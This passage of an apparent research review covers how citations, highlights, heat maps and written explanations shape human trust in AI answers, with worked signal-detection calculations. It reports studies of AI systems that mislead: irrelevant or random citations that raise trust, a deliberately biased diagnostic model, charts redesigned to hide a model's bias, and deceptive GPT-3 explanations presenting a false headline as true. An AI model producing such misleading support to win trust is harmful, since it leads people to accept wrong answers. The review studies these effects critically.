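| Switching | How often people change their first decision after seeing the AI's | Whether the change was for the better |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Over-reliance | Whether people also reject more right answers |
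| Rejection of right answers | Under-reliance | Whether people also accept more wrong answers |
| Time | How long people spend on an answer | Whether they were careful or confused |
| Checking | Whether people open a source | Why they opened it and what they understood |

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The five items gave consistent results. But no such scale can show how much a genuine display should have raised trust, because a point on the scale doesn't correspond to any amount of evidence. If researchers ask people how likely an answer is to be right, they can compare the change in that probability with the change warranted by the likelihood ratio. Any scale works for an inert display, because the warranted change is zero.

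The study also needs to define "trust" carefully. Lai and Tan use the word for the share of cases in which people followed the model's prediction, which measures agreement.

Agreement rates can greatly exaggerate an AI's influence. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets in which people made decisions with and without AI advice. People initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. When they disagreed, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. By these averages, about 75% of final decisions matched the AI's, but the advice had changed only about 10% of decisions.

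To see such changes directly, researchers ask people to decide, show them the AI's answer and let them revise. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this kind of set-up to research on advice between people, where it is called the judge-advisor framework. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure with at least two steps. It allows two more precise measures:

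- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people kept their answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Neither measure covers cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong. A convincing display could do harm in these cases by confirming a mistake that the person might otherwise have caught.

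The two-step procedure also differs from ordinary chatbot use, because most people haven't written down an answer before they ask a question. Having done so may make participants defend their answer, so studies of this kind may understate over-reliance in ordinary use. In a trial run, Warren and colleagues asked people to judge whether a claim was true, but people concentrated on the evidence and neglected the AI. The researchers then asked people to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, which measures reliance more directly.

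Clicks and time spent are the hardest measures to interpret. People can click out of interest as well as suspicion. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who reported more trust clicked more and spent less time on the results, but in Ding and colleagues' experiment, people reported less trust in the answers whose citations they checked.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

Trust scales often measure trust in a system in general, whereas reliance is a decision about one answer. As Raees and Papangelis note, people may have to rely on a system they don't trust much. They may have no time to look further, or no better source.

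Even when belief drives the decision, the size of a change in belief may not predict how many decisions change. Suppose people accept any answer they think is at least 75% likely to be right. A display that raises their belief from 80% to 90% increases their trust but changes no decisions. One that raises it from 74% to 76% changes every decision but would barely register on a trust scale. A study that measures only trust or only reliance will misjudge one of these displays.

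### Separating better judgement from greater willingness to accept

If a display makes people accept more answers, they may have become better at recognising right ones, or they may have lowered their standards. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to catch inaccurate or unfair outputs, and Berger and colleagues adapt this approach to AI advice.

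The theory assumes that each answer seems convincing to some degree, and that a person accepts it if it passes a threshold. Right answers seem more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means that the person accepts more readily. If H is the share of right answers that people accept and F is the share of wrong ones,

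d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A share of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives about 1.

Suppose people without a display accept 70 of 100 right answers and 40 of 100 wrong ones. With a display, they accept 80 and 53.

d′ without the display = 0.524 − (−0.253) = 0.78

d′ with the display = 0.842 − 0.075 = 0.77

Sensitivity has hardly changed, while the response criterion, c, has fallen from −0.14 to −0.46. The display has made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect answers, but no better at telling them apart.

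The effect on the overall score depends on how often the AI is right. A correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the shares of correct decisions are:

Without the display: 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 69%

With the display: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.47 = 76.7%

If the AI is right only half the time, the score falls from 65% to 63.5%. The last column of the table adds a display that actually helps people judge.

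| | No display | The display | A more helpful display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 53% | 30% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.14 | −0.46 | −0.16 |
| Correct decisions, AI right 90% of the time | 69% | 76.7% | 79% |
| Correct decisions, AI right 50% of the time | 65% | 63.5% | 75% |

When the AI is right 90% of the time, people get similar scores with the two displays, even though one display leads them to accept far more wrong answers. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%, higher than people using either display. Berger and colleagues likewise find that when an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, those people do better when they take more of its advice. A higher overall score therefore doesn't show that a display helps people judge the AI's answers.

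The break-even point is the accuracy p at which the extra right answers that people accept balance the extra wrong ones:

0.10 × p = 0.13 × (1 − p)

p = 0.13 / 0.23 = 57%

This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even accuracy rises to about 93%, so the display does more harm than good even when the AI is right 90% of the time. The ratio may be higher than ten to one in medicine or law.

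Overall accuracy can also hide a greater tendency to accept wrong answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that plausible explanations lowered the rate at which 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers by about 13 percentage points, but lowered their overall accuracy by less than 2 points.

These estimates need a lot of data. If each percentage in the worked case came from 100 independent decisions, the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity would run from about −0.53 to 0.51, so the display could have made people considerably better or worse at judging. A study this small could detect the shift in response bias but couldn't establish that sensitivity had stayed the same.

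Calculating sensitivity separately for each participant causes another problem, because z is infinite when somebody accepts all the answers of one kind or none of them. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could recognise AI teammates, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 4 out of 4 becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. With few answers, this correction largely determines the result. A participant who judges every answer correctly gets a d′ of 2.6 with four answers of each kind and 4.5 with forty.

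### Common faults and how to spot them

If all the AI's answers are right, every rise in acceptance looks like an improvement. In the worked case, such a study would report only the rise from 70% to 80%. A study with this fault has no figure for wrong answers in its results. Li and Aral used questions with no agreed answer, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime. Their design can therefore show whether invalid references raise trust, but not whether they lead people to accept false answers.

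The opposite mistake is to include so many wrong answers that participants become unusually suspicious. An even split of right and wrong answers lets researchers measure both rates efficiently and then recalculate the overall score for a realistic accuracy, as above. But people who see an AI fail half the time may set a stricter threshold for accepting its answers than they would with a real product.

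Some studies treat ratings from the same person as independent, although they tend to be alike. One sign of this is a sample size in the statistics that is much larger than the number of participants. Ding and colleagues had 303 participants rate up to ten answers each, but their main test, F(2, 3037) = 10.23, treats the roughly 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person. If the correlation between one person's ratings is above about 0.26, correcting for it would make the result non-significant at the 5% level.

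Li and Aral allowed for this when comparing valid with invalid references. They also checked their results by randomly reshuffling which participants had received which treatment, and all but one result kept its level of significance. Questions repeat as well as participants. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of human participants. It reused 60 cases in several arms, and its statistical model includes a term for how hard each case was.

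Correll and colleagues had 27 or 28 people in each arm, which gives a comparison of two arms an 80% chance of detecting a large difference, three-quarters of a standard deviation. Studies of that size will often miss smaller effects, and those that reach significance will tend to look bigger than they are. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 53% in the worked case, a study with one wrong answer per person needs about 230 people in each arm. The difference between a genuine and an inert display may well be smaller, and detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people.

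A small study that finds no significant effect hasn't shown that there is none. Lukassen and colleagues handle this by choosing in advance a range of effects too small to matter and calculating the probability that the true effect lies inside it. In one comparison, written explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, but this probability was 35%, far too low to conclude that the explanations made no difference.

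Participants often have little or nothing at stake. Ding and colleagues paid everyone $2 for a task that typically took 17 minutes, and nothing depended on how well people judged the answers. Lai and Tan paid 5 cents per review plus 2 cents for each correct decision. Flat pay and very short response times are signs of this problem. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined used lay participants, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. A doctor accountable for a diagnosis may check much more than these people did. Random assignment still makes the comparison between arms fair, but the effect may be a different size for the doctor.

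Finally, some studies treat checking as if the researchers had randomly assigned it. Ding and colleagues randomly assigned the citations, but participants chose whether to check them. The abstract nevertheless reports "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", which sounds as though checking lowered trust. It may have, if people found that the links were irrelevant. But people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check it, as Ding and colleagues' own theory predicts. Or a strange answer may have caused both the doubt and the checking.

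To measure how checking affects trust, researchers have to assign it at random, either by opening the source automatically for half the participants or by encouraging half to open it. Suppose encouragement raises the share of answers that people check from 10% to 50%, and average trust falls by 0.4 points. Dividing 0.4 by the increase of 40 percentage points gives an estimated drop of 1 point for each additional check. This estimate is valid only if encouragement affects trust solely through checking, and a message asking people to check the source may itself suggest that the answer is unreliable.

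## What citations do to trust when they are wrong or irrelevant

People tend to trust AI answers slightly more when the answers have citations, even if some of the citations are irrelevant or broken. The main evidence comes from two randomised experiments run in the spring of 2024. Participants in both seldom opened the citations, so the results mostly show how citations affect people who don't read them. Studies in which people read the sources have had quite different results.

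### Citations to random pages

Ding and colleagues had 303 people each type ten questions into a website and rate their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The site cut each answer to three sentences and showed it with zero, one or five citations, and each person saw the same number every time. The links were either relevant to the answer or taken at random from other people's questions, and none of them had influenced what ChatGPT wrote.

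| Citations shown | Average trust | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

These increases are small. Even the larger one is less than a fifth of the ratings' standard deviation, which was more than 2 points. The difference between one citation and five was far from statistically significant. Participants chose their own questions and may have already known many of the answers. Nobody graded the answers for accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether citations led people to accept wrong answers.

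Because the researchers assigned citations at random, the mere presence of one had a likelihood ratio of 1, even when the link was relevant.

According to the abstract, the rise in trust "held true even when the citations were random". The regression in the supplement doesn't establish this:

Relevant citations compared with none = +0.394

Random citations compared with relevant ones = −0.268

Random citations compared with none = 0.394 − 0.268 = +0.126

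The preprint doesn't report whether the 0.126 is statistically significant, and it probably isn't. The group sizes and the spread of the ratings suggest a standard error of about 0.11, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.3. Each person gave about ten ratings, and accounting for that would widen the interval further. The AAAI conference version, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), has a new title and author order, but its abstract makes the same claim.

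The −0.268 difference is hard to explain. A link's address appeared only when a participant moved the mouse over its number, so random and relevant citations looked the same before that. Participants did this for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations. To lower the overall average by 0.268, random links would have had to lower trust in each checked answer by more than 2.5 points. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Checking a random link also didn't lower a participant's trust on later questions. The difference may therefore be mostly chance, since only 87 people saw random links and 110 saw relevant ones.

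If so, the abstract may be right even though the regression doesn't show it. For most answers, participants had no way to tell relevant citations from irrelevant ones, so it makes sense to combine them. Answers with any citation averaged 8.14, about 0.4 points more than answers without one. That difference is probably the best estimate of the effect of an unchecked citation in this experiment.

Looking at a random citation seems to remove the trust it adds. Answers whose random citations were checked averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Participants may also have checked mainly the answers they already doubted.

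### Broken links in AI search results

Li and Aral used a much larger sample, 4,927 people who resembled the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. All of them rated the same nine answers, which came from Google's AI Overviews. One group of 814 people saw the answers without references, and another group of 785 saw them with clickable links. (The remaining participants tested other features.)

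References raised trust by 0.091 points on a 7-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The published standard error of 0.020 implies a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.13, but only if the nine ratings from each person are independent. When Li and Aral checked the result by randomly reshuffling the groups, the p-value was 0.030, which corresponds to an interval of about 0.01 to 0.17. References therefore probably raise trust, but the effect could be close to zero. Participants were also slightly more willing to share answers with references, by 0.121 points.

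To test invalid references, Li and Aral replaced one link in each of seven answers. The new link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the reference group saw three of the seven answers with the bad link and four with the original. Trust was 0.021 points lower when the link was bad, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.01).

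Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid. The result fits that conclusion but doesn't show that invalid references raise trust as much as valid ones. The lower end of the interval is a loss of 0.05, which would cancel more than half of the average gain from references. For irrelevant pages alone, the interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.12, too wide to be of much use. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when every link is bad, because the researchers replaced only one link in an answer.

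Participants probably did not notice the bad links. They did not click significantly more or spend significantly longer on answers with bad links, and participants whose first answer had one trusted the whole set about as much as everyone else. This makes the result less surprising, because a broken link can't lower anyone's trust until they try to open it.

### Differences by topic and education

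References significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, and civilian oversight of the police. They had no significant effect for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each topic has only a ninth of the data, but a separate test for differences between topics was significant (p = 0.03 after adjustment for multiple tests).

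The inflation answer was partly wrong. The question was about government policies to fight inflation, but the answer included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article on "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", so a reader who paid attention to the article's subject could have spotted the mistake. Li and Aral left this answer out of their comparison between valid and invalid links because its original reference was already bad. They kept it in their comparison between references and no references, where references raised people's trust in it.

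References raised trust more among people without a college degree than among those with one, and more among people who had not worked in technology. They also had a larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans. Li and Aral describe people with less education as more vulnerable to misleading references. But this group also trusted AI search less in general, so references may have brought them closer to the level of trust that graduates already had. Whether that level is too high depends on how good the answers were, which Li and Aral did not grade.

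### Votes for answers with more citations

People using a chatbot can sometimes choose between answers. Search Arena is a website where a visitor asks a question, receives answers from two unnamed AI search models, and votes for the one they prefer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes from the spring of 2025. They used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, s, and estimates how much a feature of the answers affects the vote:

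P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βd))

Here, d is the normalised difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of citations. The coefficient β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so answers with more citations tended to win.

Miroyan and colleagues then examined whether the citations supported the claims beside them. This required collecting and reading the cited pages, so they used a sample of about 800 conversations. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it, or contradicting it. The last column of the table shows how often an answer would win if it had one more unit of that kind of citation and the two models were equally strong.

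| Cited page | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Contradicts the claim | Not significant | |

Supporting and irrelevant citations correlated with winning users' votes to almost the same degree. Miroyan and colleagues take this as a sign that the mere presence of citations may influence users, which would be concerning if developers trained models on such votes. But they describe their analysis as "purely correlational", and several other explanations could account for the similar coefficients.

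Length is probably the most important confounder. Longer answers won more often (coefficient 0.334), and they have room for more claims and more citations of every kind. Users might prefer an answer because it covers more, which would make its irrelevant citations appear to have helped. A model that searches more widely may also produce both better answers and more irrelevant citations.

Labelling errors could also bring the two coefficients closer together. If Gemini marked some good citations as irrelevant, the coefficient for irrelevant citations would partly reflect good ones. The label also covered some fairly mild faults. The examples the researchers looked at included pages that were loosely related to the claim and claims that went slightly beyond the page. These are much harder to notice than the random links in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

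One unit on the normalised scale may represent a different number of citations for each label, so the coefficients also don't mean that one irrelevant citation wins as many votes as one supporting citation. The result for contradicting citations is even harder to interpret, because users may have noticed some contradictions and marked those answers down, or the sample may have contained too few contradicting citations to measure an effect.

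A vote also doesn't measure trust, because someone may prefer an answer that is clearer or more thorough without believing it more. On 100 sampled votes, experts agreed with users' choices 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for guessing. The votes therefore reflect something about the answers, but they don't show which answer was correct.

### Which source is named, and where it appears

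Votes on Search Arena also varied with the type of source. Citing technology sites, blogs and social media was associated with winning slightly more often, and citing Wikipedia with losing (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date for questions about current events. In one case about sports news, users preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages to one that cited Wikipedia. Users with such preferences may be responding sensibly to the content of the answers rather than judging the sources.

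A familiar name may have a much larger effect. In a UK Ipsos survey on AI answers that cite media brands, reported by the trade publication Press Gazette, trust in the answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the brand and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. The survey shows only a correlation, but if the name does affect trust, a false attribution to a respected broadcaster could be more misleading than a link to an unknown site. The EBU and BBC audit found several such false attributions.

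Making sources easier to see does not necessarily make people think better of an answer. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared four layouts with 394 participants: a list that users had to open, cards that appeared when they hovered over a citation, a list at the foot of the answer, and a sidebar next to the text. The layout had little effect on how participants rated their experience, but their agreement changed more with the sidebar than with the other layouts. A study that measured only ratings would have missed this effect on opinions. Every layout had sources, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an answer has none.

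### When people read the sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that sources can help people. The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. The answers varied in whether they were correct, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included clickable sources. The researchers created the answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, so the sources resembled those in real products.

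When answers included sources, participants relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones, so the sources must have helped them tell the two apart at least somewhat.

This differs from the results of Ding and colleagues partly because of the task. Kim and colleagues asked questions with definite answers, which participants could look for on the linked page. Participants also had to answer each question themselves instead of only rating the AI's answer. In an earlier study of 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues had seen participants look for sources to verify details. The participants were less likely to rely on a wrong answer when the sources had helpful information. A random or broken link offers no such help, and the experiment had no group that saw only bad links.

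Participants also reported more confidence in their final answers when they had sources. Someone who measured only confidence might have concluded that the sources caused over-trust, even though people relied on fewer wrong answers.

But people can read a source and still misjudge it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval system built for the study, along with the passages it cited. They had to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could keep or change their own.

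The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. To see how the citations were involved, Chanda and colleagues looked at the cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

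The physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when none did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without containing the evidence that settles the question.

The numbers are small, and nobody randomly assigned which citations seemed supportive. A physician who was unsure may have found CORA's answer more convincing, and so both judged the passage more generously and switched answers. Some questions may also have had a particularly tempting wrong answer. All the physicians saw citations, so the study can't show how often they would have given up a right answer without them.

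The physicians also had reason to trust apparent support, which was an informative though far from perfect signal that an answer was right. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time if most of them saw support in at least one citation, and 65.8% of the time if they did not. By these figures, apparent support was about 1.9 times as common with right answers as with wrong ones.

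In fact, the physicians would have scored higher if they had followed CORA more often. Among the 144 disagreements in the table where a citation seemed supportive, CORA was right in 121:

Following CORA every time = 121 / 144 = 84% right

What the physicians did = (93 + 8) / 144 = 70% right

The doctors accepted most of the wrong answers that seemed well supported, but they were also too reluctant to accept right ones. Always following CORA would have gained them 28 right answers and lost them 8. These results don't show that doctors should always defer to the system, because giving up a correct diagnosis may do more harm than failing to correct a wrong one, and CORA's accuracy on exam-style questions may not carry over to patients.

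### Why sources help in some experiments and mislead in others

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that people were much more likely to trust the better of two answers when told the truth about where the answers came from. Participants saw two answers to the same question and said which they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with this information added. The share of judgements that favoured the better answer rose from 84 of 300 (28%) to 165 of 300 (55%).

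The information took three forms: a list of the passages behind an answer, links from each statement to its source, and a description of how much of the topic the answer covered. Participants might read that an answer without sources "has no traceable origin". Direct switches from the worse answer to the better one were most common with linked statements (27 of 100 judgements), followed by lists of passages (23) and coverage notes (19). Since some switches occurred with coverage notes, the total of 165 isn't due to sources alone.

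Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 judgements, so the result depends heavily on how those six behaved. Participants also judged the same pair twice, and only the added information changed in between. Many could have guessed that the researchers expected them to use it.

Even with the added information, 45% of the judgements did not favour the better answer. Some participants preferred the other answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others saw no need for sources when the question was a matter of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

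For the two kinds of source information, the system by design wrote the better answer from relevant documents and the worse one from the model's memory. A participant who always chose the answer with sources, without reading them, would have chosen the better answer every time. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the same habit would have led that person to trust answers with random links.

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers and always choose the one with citations. If the better answer always has the citations, they choose correctly 100 times. If a coin toss decides which answer gets the citations, the same behavior leads to about 50 correct choices. Łajewska and Balog's results are close to the first case because their displays accurately reflected a difference between the answers, while Ding and colleagues' results are close to the second because chance decided who saw citations.

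Real products fall somewhere in between. Users of a product that attaches links to nearly every answer have to open the sources, as Kim and colleagues' participants could. They also have to judge those sources more accurately than the physicians sometimes did.

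## What highlights, heat maps and explanations do to trust and decisions

Highlights and explanations often make people more willing to accept AI answers, including wrong ones. But some experiments found no measurable effect, and in others a clearer display made people trust a bad model less. Readers can see what these displays contain without opening a source, as they would have to with a citation, so the content has more chance to affect their judgment.

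### Highlighted text

In *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to highlight the facts they took from a question. The model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes an answer with tags around the phrases that refer to them, and software turns the tags into colours. Models answered somewhat more accurately when they wrote the tags, so the tags probably influenced the answers.

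To test whether coloured highlights help readers, Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 students to each judge ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Both groups saw answers from the same pool, half of which were wrong, but only one group saw them highlighted. The students had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
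| Right answers judged correctly | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27.8% | 45.2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.11 | −0.45 |

The last two rows are calculated from the percentages. The highlights made students more willing to accept any answer, and there is no sign that they helped students tell right answers from wrong ones. If we treat the roughly 600 judgements as independent, the shift in response bias is about three standard errors and the fall in sensitivity is about one. That fall and the improvement on right answers could both be due to chance.

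The true rise in accepted wrong answers may be smaller than 17 points, because Nguyen and colleagues counted a student who ran out of time as having rejected the answer. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would have lowered their acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise people's overall accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 17 sets of questions, because the models usually answer correctly. Based on the figures in the table, highlights break even when the model is right about 75% of the time. The models did worse than that on one set of spatial puzzles, where highlights lowered people's estimated accuracy by about 2 points.

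### Model statistics and charts

In Correll and colleagues' experiment with the model that predicted every Black man would fail the bar exam, 83 people judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about the university where computer scientists built the model. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar past candidates.

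| | Basic information | Plus accuracy statistics | Plus charts and similar candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 69.5% (both groups combined) | | 82.6% |
| Trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 26.4 (both groups combined) | | 34.2 |
| Fairness to different races (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The third group also showed more over-reliance on the study's measure, following the model in 89.3% of errors, compared with 75.3% for the other two groups. Trust differed significantly only between the first and third groups, so the accuracy statistics alone had no clear effect on trust, although the groups were small.

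The results for fairness are weaker. Participants answered four questions about it, and only the one about race showed a significant difference (p = 0.035). The questions about gender (p = 0.48), overall bias (p = 0.16) and ethics (p = 0.13) did not. A standard correction for asking four questions would require a p-value below 0.0125, so the result for race could also be due to chance. On average, though, people with more information gave slightly more favourable ratings on all four questions.

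In their comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified what the model was using, and nobody got it fully right.

The extra material was accurate but not neutral. The profiles of similar candidates showed their actual exam results, not what the model would have predicted for them. Only a fraction of the Black men had failed, so showing actual results helped hide that the model would have predicted that all of them would fail. The experiment is good evidence that selected facts can mislead people, but it doesn't show that irrelevant charts in general do.

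In *The impact of placebic explanations on trust in intelligent systems* (2019), a small laboratory study, Eiband and colleagues tested a nutrition app with real explanations, with explanations that contained no information, and with none. People reported similar trust with the empty explanations and the real ones. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that people with legal training were much more willing to trust a discriminatory bail model when its explanation left out race and gender.

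Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, found that the better people understood charts explaining a biased model's decisions, the less they trusted the model, mainly because they were more likely to notice its bias. In a series of studies, 818 non-experts saw charts from five tools, including LIME and SHAP, that explained a model's decisions about loans.

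The researchers then varied the charts to test whether this relationship was causal. Stating how much each factor counted, instead of leaving people to work it out from the chart, modestly improved understanding and made bias slightly easier to detect. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing the chart so that people noticed less bias raised it by 0.19, even though the model was no fairer. A company could therefore gain trust, less honestly, by redesigning the chart instead of fixing an unfair model.

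Both groups showed people unfair models, but Correll and colleagues deliberately left out any measure of how much race and gender mattered, while Kaufman and colleagues used charts that showed this. More information lowered trust when it included what people needed to know to judge the model.

### Heat maps and marks on medical images

The effect of explanations on clinicians' trust varies a lot between studies. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies published by March 2023. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation. Of the seven studies that used medical images, four found increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear.

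These counts are only a rough guide. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies, and one of the imaging studies had only two physicians. In another, 70% of the pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but people aren't always good at judging what changed their minds. In one of the more informative studies, 41 physicians and pharmacists received advice on chemotherapy prescriptions from an AI. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

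One of the studies that found no effect on trust did find an effect on diagnosis. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave chest X-rays and written advice to radiologists and to physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Some of the X-rays had marks showing where the problem was. A label attributed the advice to either an AI or an experienced radiologist.

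The marks raised diagnostic accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.12). The two gains are similar, and the main analysis did not test the difference between them, so these results do not show that only the non-radiologists benefited. The marks had no significant effect on either group's confidence. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident on a 7-point scale when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI, so the label affected their confidence more than the marks did.

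All the advice in this experiment was correct, so it can't show whether the marks would lead to over-reliance.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) found in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* that 12 British radiographers qualified to write diagnostic reports mostly kept to their own judgement when shown AI output. Each looked at 18 examinations of arms, shoulders or hands, first without help, then with Grad-CAM heat maps, and finally with the AI's verdict of normal or abnormal.

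In the 144 cases where the radiographers saw an abnormality, the heat map fully matched the location they identified in 22%, partly matched it in 32% and did not match it in 46%. They trusted the AI more when they agreed with its heat map (correlation about 0.58) and when they agreed with its verdict (about 0.37). But they said they would change their diagnosis in only 2 of 216 cases and might change it in another 35. Their trust in the AI had practically no correlation with their willingness to change their diagnosis.

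Trust that depends on agreement is partly sensible, because a map that highlights healthy bone may well be a sign of a faulty model. But if the expert is wrong, a map that repeats the mistake will look trustworthy. The study can't separate these cases because Rainey and colleagues had no independent diagnoses and took the radiographers' majority opinion as correct. By that standard, the AI was wrong on four of the 30 examinations. Every radiographer also saw the heat maps, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have trusted the AI without the maps.

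Two larger experiments included advice the researchers knew was wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time without AI.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy without a heat map | Change in accuracy with a heat map |
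|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model's heat maps sometimes marked irrelevant features such as low bone density, so clinicians could have used them to spot the bias. But accuracy with the biased model was only 2.3 points higher with heat maps than without (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps did little to protect patients from the biased advice, though they didn't appear to make it more harmful.

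*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., Radiology, 2024) compared two kinds of AI explanation with 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. One marked the important area on the image, and the other compared the image with a typical example. When the AI was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with marks and 85.3% with comparisons. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with marks and 26.1% with comparisons. The marks helped physicians use correct advice, but neither explanation stopped most of them from following incorrect advice.

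### Written explanations

A written explanation can change people's beliefs by giving them new reasons, so its effect depends heavily on its content. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after an AI's feedback. Some people rated news headlines and others rated trivia. About half of the feedback was wrong. One group saw only a verdict of true or false, and another also saw reasons written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

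One of the false headlines was that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation presented it as true and described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. Details like these make a claim sound as if someone has looked it up.

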